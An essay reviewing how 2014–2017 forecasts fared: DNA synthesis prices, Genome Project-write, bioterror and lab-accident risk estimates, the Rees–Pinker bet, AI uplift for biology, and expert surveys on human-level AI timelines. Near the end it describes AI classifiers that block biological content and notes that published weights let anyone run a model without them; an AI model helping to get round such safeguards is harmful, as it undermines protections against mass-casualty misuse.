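By Carlson's figures, DNA sequencing cost $0.05 per base in 2003 and gene synthesis cost $4, and the price of sequencing then fell much faster. The first human genome cost about $3 billion to read, and by 2016 the price was below $1,000. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports a fall from $10,000 to around $600 over the most recent decade, or about 25% a year. Some sellers already charge less, and *Sequencing Costs* (mathurind, 2025) gives $3 per billion bases as achievable on most modern machines. Laboratories read each position of a human genome about 30 times to catch errors, so a genome requires reading 90 billion bases, which costs $270 at that price, before sample preparation.

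The Stanford review also reports that the price of gene synthesis fell from $4 per base in 2003 to $0.04 in 2023, which is twice Carlson's price for 2017 and about the current list price for fragments. Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* is less optimistic, giving a price of €0.1–0.3 per base and saying that writing DNA "hasn't enjoyed the same price drop".

Demand accounts for part of the difference. Doctors and researchers need a fresh reading for every patient, tumour or virus sample, whereas bacteria can copy a written sequence for almost nothing. Competition matters too, as the history of sequencing suggests. In 2014 Carlson noted that sequencing prices had also gone flat, and blamed the dominance of one manufacturer, Illumina, which had no reason to cut prices until a serious rival appeared. Rivals have since appeared and prices have fallen again, which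 fits his explanation. The latest curves, on synthesis (2025), use a machine from one of these rivals, Ultima Genomics. It can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of human work to start a run.

### Arrays and enzymes

Several companies have promised the same kind of breakthrough for writing DNA. Gen9, which the MIT professor Joseph Jacobson founded in 2009, was already selling genes for around $0.07 per base in 2013, and its chief executive said costs would soon fall by orders of magnitude. The head of another start-up, Cambrian Genomics, suggested an immediate 100,000-fold fall. In December 2015, *MIT professor's startup makes synthesizing genes many times more cost effective* (Matheson, 2015) reported that dozens of researchers and companies were using Gen9's process. Three months later, Carlson knew of nobody outside universities who was paying as little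 as $0.07 per base. Ginkgo bought Gen9 in January 2017, the same month the Global Priorities Project published its claim.

The technology behind such promises is the array, a chip on which a machine makes thousands of different oligos at once in tiny amounts. The older method makes each oligo separately in a small column, in far larger quantities than a gene requires. Arrays use much less material, but in 2014 their oligos were generally of lower quality. When Carlson later estimated the size of the array market on his blog, Synthesis, most genes were still made from column oligos, and a modest but growing share were made from array oligos. By 2025 suppliers could readily assemble genes from array oligos, whose price people in the industry put at between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base.

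This is the best evidence that writing DNA has kept getting cheaper, even though gene prices don't show it. Even the top of that range is a thirty-fifth of what Twist charges per base for a fragment. The difference pays for joining the oligos, removing errors, checking the result, shipping it and keeping the company running. Someone skilled enough to assemble the oligos could in principle avoid much of that cost. Carlson adds that reliable data on array prices is hard to find.

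Gene prices also seem to be falling again. In March 2025 Elegen, a Californian company that copies DNA without living cells, cut its prices by 25%, to a minimum of $0.15 per base pair. Ten months later its minimum was $0.07. Some of this drop only narrowed the gap with its rivals, which had been much cheaper, but its customers now get DNA of clonal quality for the price of an ordinary fragment. Several other firms have replaced the old chemistry with enzymes that add the bases. Carlson saw no such alternative close to market in 2014. Enzymatic synthesis has since reached the market, but it has not yet pushed the advertised price of an ordinary gene below $0.07 per base pair.

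### Genome Project-write

The boldest forecast of the period came on 2 June 2016, when Boeke (2016) and 24 co-authors proposed in Science a sequel to the Human Genome Project that would write large genomes instead of reading them. Its main aim was to cut the costs of "engineering and testing" genomes of 0.1 to 100 billion base pairs in cell lines by more than 1,000-fold within ten years, which would require the costs to halve about every year.

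Carlson was one of the co-authors, and had estimated less than three months earlier that gene prices were falling by 5% a year. At that rate, prices would have fallen 40% in ten years, but the target required a 99.9% drop. Meeting it would have required prices to fall for the whole decade as fast as they did from 2014 to 2017, the fastest stretch in Carlson's table.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the target covered more than the price of DNA. Much of the expense is in joining long pieces, getting them into cells and testing whether the cells still work. The group also expected the project to bring prices down, as the Human Genome Project had done for sequencing.

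The deadline passed in June 2026, and the price of DNA shows that the project missed its target for whole genomes. The project's proposal put the cost of building a human genome in 2016 at more than the $3 billion spent on reading the first one. Cutting $3 billion a thousandfold gives a target of $3 million, or a tenth of a cent for each of the genome's 3 billion base pairs. That has to cover everything, but at today's lowest list price the fragments alone would cost $210 million. If the true cost in 2016 was ten times higher, the target becomes $30 million, still only a seventh of the cost of the fragments. Array oligos are cheap enough, since 6 billion bases would cost between $60,000 and $6 million at the prices quoted to Carlson, but nobody can turn them into a working human genome for a few million dollars.

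A defender could reply that engineering a genome need not mean building all of it. One proposed pilot project, an "ultrasafe" human cell line resistant to viruses and cancer, would change only about 1% of the genome. The 30 million base pairs of DNA needed would have cost about $10 million at GenScript's 2014 price and would cost about $2 million as fragments today. That is a fivefold fall, helped by the switch to a cheaper product. The target was not tied to a standard task whose cost could be measured at the start and the end, so the cost of testing remains open to argument, but it would have to have fallen far more than 1,000-fold to offset the smaller fall in the cost of DNA.

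Money was short from the beginning. The project's organizers hoped to launch in 2016 with $100 million in commitments. That October their white paper, *Genome Project-write* (Boeke, Church and colleagues, 2016), reported an offer of $250,000 from the software company Autodesk and a need for four matching gifts. Its draft roadmap called for five years of technology development, then a "shift into high gear" on whole genomes. In 2018 the project's leaders chose a much smaller first common goal, virus-resistant cells.

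The white paper also gives a date for a smaller project. An international consortium led by Jef Boeke was rewriting the genome of baker's yeast, which has 12 million base pairs, a 250th of the human total. It had finished one of the sixteen chromosomes, and the authors thought the whole genome might be complete "possibly as early as 2017". In November 2023 the consortium reported a living yeast cell with more than half of its DNA synthetic. In January 2025 researchers finished the last of the sixteen chromosomes, but they had not yet combined them all in one cell. The word "possibly" makes the date a weak forecast, but it was at least seven years too early for a genome far smaller than any covered by the thousandfold target.

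## Warnings that small groups could make dangerous pathogens

The Global Priorities Project cited the falling price of DNA to argue that terrorists might eventually be able to make a pathogen that threatens civilisation. Gene prices have since levelled off. Besides affordable DNA, an attacker needs skill, equipment, secrecy and the wish to cause a catastrophe, and the catastrophe researchers wrote much less about these.

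### Three warnings and their conditions

In September 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute called it "plausible that once the technology is here" a single undetected terrorist group could develop and release engineered pathogens. Beckstead and Ord used almost the same sentence in their chapter for the British government, but softened "plausible" to "possible" and the condition to "once the field has matured over the next few decades". They added that pandemics "currently pose a greater threat".

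In January 2017, the Global Priorities Project called it "close to impossible at present" to make a pathogen that would spread worldwide and kill or sterilise nearly everyone. But it thought research had already shown that altered viruses might kill millions or even billions.

All three warnings rest on the argument that evolution tends to limit how deadly natural diseases become, because a disease that kills its victims too fast runs out of people to infect, and that engineering might remove this limit. The claim about natural diseases has good support. Infectious disease accounted for only 31 of the 833 plant and animal extinctions since 1500 that the Global Priorities Project counted. *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, an essay critical of Ord's later work on biological risk, reports only one confirmed mammal extinction from disease, a species of rat on Christmas Island. Experts disagree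 about whether engineering could remove the limit.

| Claim | Deadline or condition | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One undetected group could make and release engineered pathogens (Future of Humanity Institute) | "Once the technology is here" | Not yet due |
| The same claim (Beckstead and Ord) | Once the field matures, "over the next few decades" | Not due before about 2034 |
| Pandemics "currently pose a greater threat" (Beckstead and Ord) | 2014 | Supported so far |
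| "Close to impossible at present" (Global Priorities Project) | January 2017 | Nothing on record contradicts it |
| Terrorists "could eventually gain" the capacity (Global Priorities Project) | None | No date can prove it wrong |

The third claim would be weaker if Covid-19 turned out to have come from a laboratory. Even without Covid-19, Ebola has killed about 17,000 people since 2014, including more than 3,500 in the 2026 outbreak in Congo, while engineered pathogens have caused no confirmed deaths in that time.

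*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quoted two earlier forecasts that gave dates, including one from a US commission led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. In December 2008 the commission warned that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was likelier than a nuclear one. No such attack happened. Letters containing the poison ricin were sent to President Obama in April 2013, but they hurt nobody. A forecast of at least 50% for an event that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.25 or worse, which is no better than always forecasting 50%.

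The commission's warning applied only if the world failed to act "decisively and with great urgency", so a defender could argue that prevention worked. But in 2011 Graham and Talent themselves reported that the United States was still unprepared for a large biological attack.

The other forecast with a date came from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory. In 2007 it suggested that within ten years, synthesising almost any disease-causing virus "may be easier" than obtaining it by other means. This came true only for expert laboratories and a few viruses that no longer circulate, such as horsepox, which a Canadian team recreated in 2017.

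### The skill objection

Jefferson and colleagues, social scientists at King's College London, published their article a month before the Future of Humanity Institute's brief. They described five "myths" about synthetic biology, including the beliefs that it was removing the need for skill and that cheaper DNA would make it easier for terrorists to create biological weapons. They objected that policymakers treated speculation about the future as a description of the present, but did not claim that there was no threat.

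Their main argument concerned tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing something or by working beside someone who can do it, and that they cannot fully write down. Students in iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition, have professors to guide them, but one who hoped to learn laboratory work gave it up after a few weeks because there was no time to master the basics. Amateur biologists in Manchester found that the hardest part of one simple exercise was handling a pipette, which took experienced people weeks to learn. Participants at a workshop the authors held compared the field to aeronautics, where engineers build aeroplanes from standard parts, but those parts don't enable members of the public to build and fly one.

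Professionals depend on tacit knowledge too. In 2002 American researchers made a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA, and commentators took this as proof that terrorists could follow the published recipe. Kathleen Vogel, who studies weapons programmes, later interviewed the team and found that its success had depended on a delicate craft technique that was harder than the published account suggested. Jefferson and colleagues also pointed out that the most frightening experiments of the period did not produce their results by design. In 2001 Australian scientists accidentally made mousepox far deadlier to mice while trying to make mice infertile.

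The need for tacit knowledge was a real barrier in 2014 but might not last. Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and a colleague had argued in 2009 that synthetic biology was a "sustained, well-funded assault" on that need. Jefferson and colleagues acknowledged that either biology will really become an engineering discipline, which would make it easier for outsiders, or the field's promoters have promised too much.

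Another reply is that the dangerous person may already have the skill. Graham and Talent worried about a small team with graduate training, and the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Evidence about students and hobbyists has little bearing on such people. The geneticist George Church made a third reply, that misuse was unlikely but could have worse consequences than chemical or nuclear weapons.

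The objection is therefore strong against the idea that almost anybody would soon be able to make a biological weapon, but weaker against Beckstead and Ord, who were writing about one capable group some decades ahead. It has held up so far on cheap DNA, since genes now cost less than half the $0.30 per base pair that Jefferson and colleagues quoted, and no wave of biological attacks has followed.

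### Biological attacks before and since 2014

Jefferson and colleagues counted three confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents against people. A religious cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars in 1984 to keep voters away from a local election. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly between 1990 and 1995 but failed to make anyone ill, despite having a well-equipped laboratory. The anthrax letters infected at least 22 people and killed five of them.

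Since then there has been no confirmed terrorist attack with an engineered pathogen, and no biological attack that killed large numbers of people. The two best-known cases, neither of which killed anyone, involved ricin, a plant toxin that cannot spread from person to person. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made ricin for an Islamist attack, and a court later jailed him for ten years. In 2020 a Canadian woman posted ricin to Donald Trump at the White House.

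Twelve years without a catastrophe rule out only a risk far higher than any of these authors suggested. If the chance of a catastrophe were 22% every year, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in twelve years.

### The dispute over accidents in influenza laboratories

A dangerous pathogen could also be released by accident, without anyone intending harm. By 2011 two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could start a human pandemic, but critics feared that the work itself might start one.

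The scientists voluntarily paused such research in January 2012 and ended the pause a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) defended that decision with a calculation.

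They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that an infected worker sets off a global outbreak. American laboratories working with dangerous agents had reported four infections at the relevant level of containment in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Simple models put the chance that an infected worker sets off a global outbreak between 5% and 60%. The product is a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

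They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, because they assumed that the virus would infect 24–38% of 7 billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected, which gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Of the two minimums, only 17 million fits their estimate of at least 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

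Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same American records, allowed for the precautions in the Rotterdam laboratory, and estimated the chance of an infection that spread further at between 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ and 3 × 10⁻¹² per person per year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so such an infection should happen less than once in 33 billion years.

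For a laboratory with ten workers, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks down the difference. Lipsitch and Inglesby raised the objections in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, published alongside Fouchier's letter.

| Fouchier's step | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which there were none, and treat this as less than one | 4 | Nothing shows that virus laboratories are safer, and such infections have happened in other countries |
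| Count ten workers, where the average laboratory had 34 | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time inside |
| Allow for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinate the workers | 2.9 | A vaccine may not exist, or may not work on an altered strain |
| Give antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Workers at another laboratory may be the ones exposed |
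| Assume that treated workers give off less virus | 100 | The true factor is probably 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine exposed workers | 100 | Someone has to notice the exposure first |
| Assume that a virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what might spread in people |

The steps multiply to about 40 million, and four of the table's eight factors account for most of that product. The two largest, each a factor of 100, depend heavily on someone noticing the infection. Multiplying them treats the precautions as independent, but a single unnoticed infection would defeat both the drugs and the quarantine. This worry is realistic, since Rozell's *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* cited a study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5–15%.

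If 5% of infections go unnoticed, and drugs, quarantine and reduced shedding do nothing in those cases, Fouchier's estimate rises about 2,500-fold, even if he is right about everything else. It becomes one pandemic in 13 million to 160 million years of work at that laboratory. The risk is still very small, but his estimate depended heavily on one optimistic assumption.

An estimate based mostly on a study for the US government falls between those of the two sides. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported that the National Institutes of Health had given the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract to weigh the risks and benefits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017), which relies mostly on Gryphon's numbers, gives a chance of 1.8 in 100,000 that ten laboratories working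 for ten years would cause a pandemic. That is one in 5.6 million per laboratory-year, at least 550 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and at least 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's.

Rozell doubted that any calculation would settle the matter, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Several accidents had recently come to light at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Fouchier thought them irrelevant, since none had involved an engineered bird flu virus in a laboratory like Rotterdam's or caused an infection. The critics took them as evidence that procedures fail even in the best laboratories. At a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier said, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Rozell proposed choosing safer experiments from the start, which some people on both sides supported.

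Events since then provide little evidence about which estimate is right. Rozell cites a count of at least 42 laboratories working on potential pandemic viruses. If all of them had done the riskiest kind of work for twelve years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would imply a 5–40% chance of at least one pandemic, and Fouchier's estimate would imply practically none. No influenza pandemic has occurred, which favours Fouchier's estimate by a factor of less than two. Even that overstates the evidence, because few laboratories do such experiments and the funding pause lasted until December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The US government then replaced the pause with case-by-case review, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause while officials wrote a stricter policy.

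### The Rees–Pinker bet and the origin of Covid-19

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet each other $400 over whether there would be a biological disaster. They made the bet through Long Bets, a website for public predictions. According to UnHerd, Rees wins if bioterror or "bioerror" leads to "one million casualties in a single event within a six-month period" that starts no later than 31 December 2020. By bioerror Rees meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack.

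Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he feared "individual weirdos" as much as organised terrorists. Pinker replied that people overrate the odds of any disaster they can easily imagine. Unlike the Oxford warnings, Rees's claim about capability included a date, but nobody can count the people who could cause a catastrophe and haven't tried. If there were millions of them, the lack of attempts would be surprising.

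Covid-19 met the numerical condition whether or not "casualties" includes the sick, since governments reported about 1.3 million deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. The winner depends on where the virus came from.

Many of the first known COVID-19 patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and investigators' swabs from the market contained genetic traces of both the virus and animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Wuhan also has one of the world's leading centres for coronavirus research, and China has not released the records that could rule out an accident there. No evidence has emerged that the centre had the virus before the outbreak. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but the group could not exclude a laboratory leak. American intelligence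 agencies were divided, and most held their view with low confidence.

The deadline passed without a settlement. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, returned to the bet in the New Statesman in June 2021, under a headline about whether it was time to decide a winner. Matt Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, expected Rees to have to pay and thought this would be the wrong result. According to Ridley, Rees worried that naming a "villain" would aggravate relations between the United States and China.

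Pinker wins the bet if the virus came from animals, and Rees wins if it escaped from a laboratory, even if nobody had altered it. A laboratory escape would not support the warnings about small groups, because the laboratory would have belonged to a professional institution backed by a state. It would be more relevant to the influenza dispute. One laboratory pandemic in the roughly 500 laboratory-years considered above would be a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, twice the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, though a single event is poor evidence for a rate.

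### AI models that give biological advice

None of the five reports of 2014–2017 warned that general AI models would soon answer biological questions for anyone who asked. They mostly discussed AI and synthetic biology as separate dangers. The Global Priorities Project came closest in 2017, when it suggested that a superintelligence, a machine that outperforms people at every relevant task, might enable "the creation and deployment of other dangerous technologies". The models that worried biologists were much less capable than that and arrived much sooner.

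Language models also bear on the skill objection, because they can coach a beginner through problems that textbooks leave out. In April 2025 the *Virology Capabilities Test* measured this kind of practical troubleshooting. Expert virologists answered 22% of questions in their own specialities correctly, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

Answering questions about laboratory work is still different from doing it. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by asking people to draft plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks, and 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. People with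 AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though the differences could have been chance. The trial supports Jefferson and colleagues, but only for the models of mid-2025, and today's are much stronger.

Experts' forecasts have risen since then. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biological risk expert in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.85% chance that a natural one would. Superforecasters gave similar chances for the two, 0.8% for an engineered pathogen and 1% for a natural one. Experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, and superforecasters put it at 0.01%.

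In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, published a study of AI's effect on biological risk, based on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a team of top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Over a decade, that is a rise from 3% to 14%. Most of the experts expected models to need until after 2030 to match such a team, but o3 had already done so by the time the study came out.

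The experts thought that compulsory screening of DNA orders, together with strong safeguards on AI models, would bring the annual risk back down to 0.4%. The leading AI companies have adopted some safeguards voluntarily. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to obtain biological weapons. The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous biological content. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, although the company had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies kept these protections on their later flagship models into 2026.

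Such filters work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy without the filter. The experts who gave the 0.4% figure assumed that the most capable models would stay under their developers' control.

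## Dates given for human-level AI

Most biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 expected that AI would not match a team of top virologists until after 2030, but it already had. Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to check, because the event is vaguer and may be decades away. Most of the dates in the catastrophe reports seem to come from one small survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran from Oxford in 2012 and 2013, and the reports give conflicting accounts of its results.

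### The Müller–Bostrom survey

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that no major disruption held science back. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

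The pair invited 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The table gives the median year for each group. AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can think and plan in every field that people can.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences, Oxford, December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
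| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Participants in the AGI conferences, who believed that the field should return to building general intelligence, replied at the highest rate and supplied 42% of all the answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, the same as the overall median. The other three groups gave median dates from 2048 to 2050.

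These medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Seven people ticked it for the 50% chance and 28, about a sixth of the total, for the 90% chance. Counting those answers as infinitely late would make the medians later. The averages were much later than the medians because some respondents named years centuries away. The average year for a 50% chance was 2081.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought the whole idea confused would not reply. One was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, who refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents by email to find out whether these were as sceptical, but only three answered. The two from the group of most-cited researchers gave earlier dates than that group's median. Three replies are too few to settle the question, and Müller and Bostrom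 advised taking the results with "some grains of salt".

### Three versions of the same survey

Beckstead and Ord gave the British government only the dates from the most-cited researchers. This was the most defensible choice, because these respondents were the least likely to have come to the subject through an interest in superintelligence, but it cut the sample to 29. They also made a small mistake by writing that the median respondent gave an 8% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity, when that figure is the group's average.

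The Global Priorities Project used the medians for all 170 replies, reporting a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. For superintelligence, the median was 50% among the most-cited researchers and 90% in the AGI group. The project warned readers about the small sample and selection bias, but did not mention that two-fifths of the sample came from conferences devoted to building AGI.

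The Future of Humanity Institute's dates are harder to trace. According to its September 2014 brief, "leading AI researchers" surveyed in 2012 gave a 10% chance that AI could do most human jobs "within two decades", and a 50% chance that it could by 2050. That description fits Müller and Bostrom's work, but the endnote cites an earlier poll, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), which collected 35 replies from participants at an Oxford conference in January 2011. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%.

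"Within two decades" fits 2028, 17 years after the poll, much better than it fits 2024, the date from the most-cited researchers. But only eight of the poll's 35 respondents worked mainly in AI and robotics, and six were philosophers. The poll also used a stricter definition, a machine that can replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks". The brief therefore seems to have combined the dates from one survey with the respondents and definition from another.

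| Report | Figures given | Closest match in the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2014 | 10% within two decades, 50% by 2050 | The 35 replies of January 2011 |
| Beckstead and Ord, 2014 | 10% by 2024, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 | The 29 most-cited researchers |
| Global Priorities Project, 2017 | 50% by 2040 | All 170 replies |

The three reports drew on only two surveys, though policymakers who read all three could have thought there were three. Bostrom had a part in both surveys and also co-wrote the 2014 brief. Sources overlapped elsewhere too. A review of AI forecasting on the site of Coefficient Giving, the American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, relied heavily on the research group AI Impacts, whose work built on that of the Future of Humanity Institute.

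### Every task or every job

In May and June 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed a much larger and more representative group for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied.

"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" (2017) kept the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey but made the definition much more demanding. Machines now had to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this within nine years, or by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

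A smaller group answered a different question, about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the researchers called the full automation of labour. The group's forecast was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years.

These answers contradict each other. The respondents put full automation 77 years after HLMI. But if machines can do every task better than people, they can do every job, so full automation should not come later.

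Much of the gap probably comes from what people had been thinking about just before they answered. Those asked about all jobs had first estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They had also named a job they expected to be among the last to go and estimated when it would. In the unprocessed data from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), their median estimates for a 50% chance of automation were 100 years for those last jobs and 90 years for all jobs, which is a small contradiction. The median for people who went straight to the question about all tasks was 40 years.

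The effect was even stronger when respondents gave a probability for a fixed year. The median probability within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all jobs.

Respondents were also more cautious when the question fixed the year instead of the probability. Those asked how long it would take to reach an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) typically said 40 years, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30%. The published forecasts average the two methods. They also combine answers that differed widely by region. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America expected it in 74.

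The contradiction is still unexplained. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in a later paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that they did not know the cause. They noted another difference between the questions, which is that only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain a gap of decades only if many respondents expected a disaster.

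### Sceptics and officials

Other experts had been more doubtful. In 2006, at a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Six voters expected it within ten years, which did not happen.

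In February 2009 about 20 leading researchers met under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body in the United States. According to Beckstead and Ord, one of the meeting's groups was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and about any large-scale loss of control, and it recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Beckstead and Ord objected that the group gave no reasons and had invited none of the people who were worried. Their criticism is fair, but the panel was judging what AI might do and gave no date that could be checked.

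In October 2016, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also predicted that general AI was decades away. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, written by a panel convened by Stanford University and published the same year, found no imminent threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy considered the risks of advanced AI more urgent and made them a priority for its grants.

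The White House's position that general AI was decades away can't be judged until the mid-2030s, unless general AI arrives first. Whether it was reasonable at the time depends on which group of machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey one believes. Those asked about jobs gave a 10% chance within 20 years, so it was reasonable for an official to say "decades". Those asked about tasks gave a 10% chance within nine years. A straight line from there to their 50% date gives about 22% at 20 years, which is too high a risk for a government to leave out of its plans.

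### What a 10% forecast for 2024 earned

AI did not meet Müller and Bostrom's definition by the end of 2024. The models of that year wrote fluent text and useful code, but none could do the whole job of a typical nurse, teacher or electrician. The 10% forecast from the most-cited researchers therefore has a Brier score of 0.01. The other groups' 10% forecasts, for dates between 2020 and 2023, have the same score, as does the 2016 survey's forecast of 10% by 2025 for its stricter definition.

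These scores are all good, but little can be learned from them. The forecasts concern nearly the same event, so they count as little more than one, and a forecast of 0% would have received a perfect score of 0. The 2014 brief's 10% forecast cannot be scored yet, because "within two decades" runs until 2034.

As of December 2026, no AI system has met the survey's definition of human-level AI. Linear interpolation between the survey's 10% and 50% dates puts the chance of a system doing so by now at 13% for the most-cited researchers and 19% for all respondents. If no system meets the definition by the end of the year, those forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.017 and 0.036, where 0 is perfect.

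The forecasts may become harder to judge within a few years. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should have said whether "most human professions" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. There are many kinds of desk job, so AI that masters those first could do most kinds of profession long before it can do the work most people do.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked attendees at their conference how likely it was that Watson, an IBM computer, would beat the champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy the following month. The median answer was 64.5%. Watson won, so the median answer earned a Brier score of 0.13, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

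Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and allowed more than one choice. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine several mental abilities in one system) and algorithms drawn from neuroscience, with 42% each. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Today's strongest models are neural networks trained on enormous datasets with very fast chips. These three ingredients have mattered most so far, but only a minority of respondents chose each one. The question is still open because HLMI has not arrived.

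### How the dates moved

The table lists the year by which respondents in each survey put the chance of human-level AI at 50%. Definitions of the term vary, so only the three surveys by AI Impacts and its partners (2016, 2022 and 2023) can be compared directly. The 2009 figure comes from Müller and Bostrom's review of earlier polls, and the 2018 and 2019 figures come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*.

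| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI or similar | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, AGI conference | 21 | 2040 (passing the Turing test) | |
| 2011, Oxford conference | 35 | 2050 | |
| 2012–13, four groups | 170 | 2040 | |
| 2016, machine learning researchers | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | | 2068 | |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | | 2060 | |
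| 2022, machine learning researchers | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023, AI researchers | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

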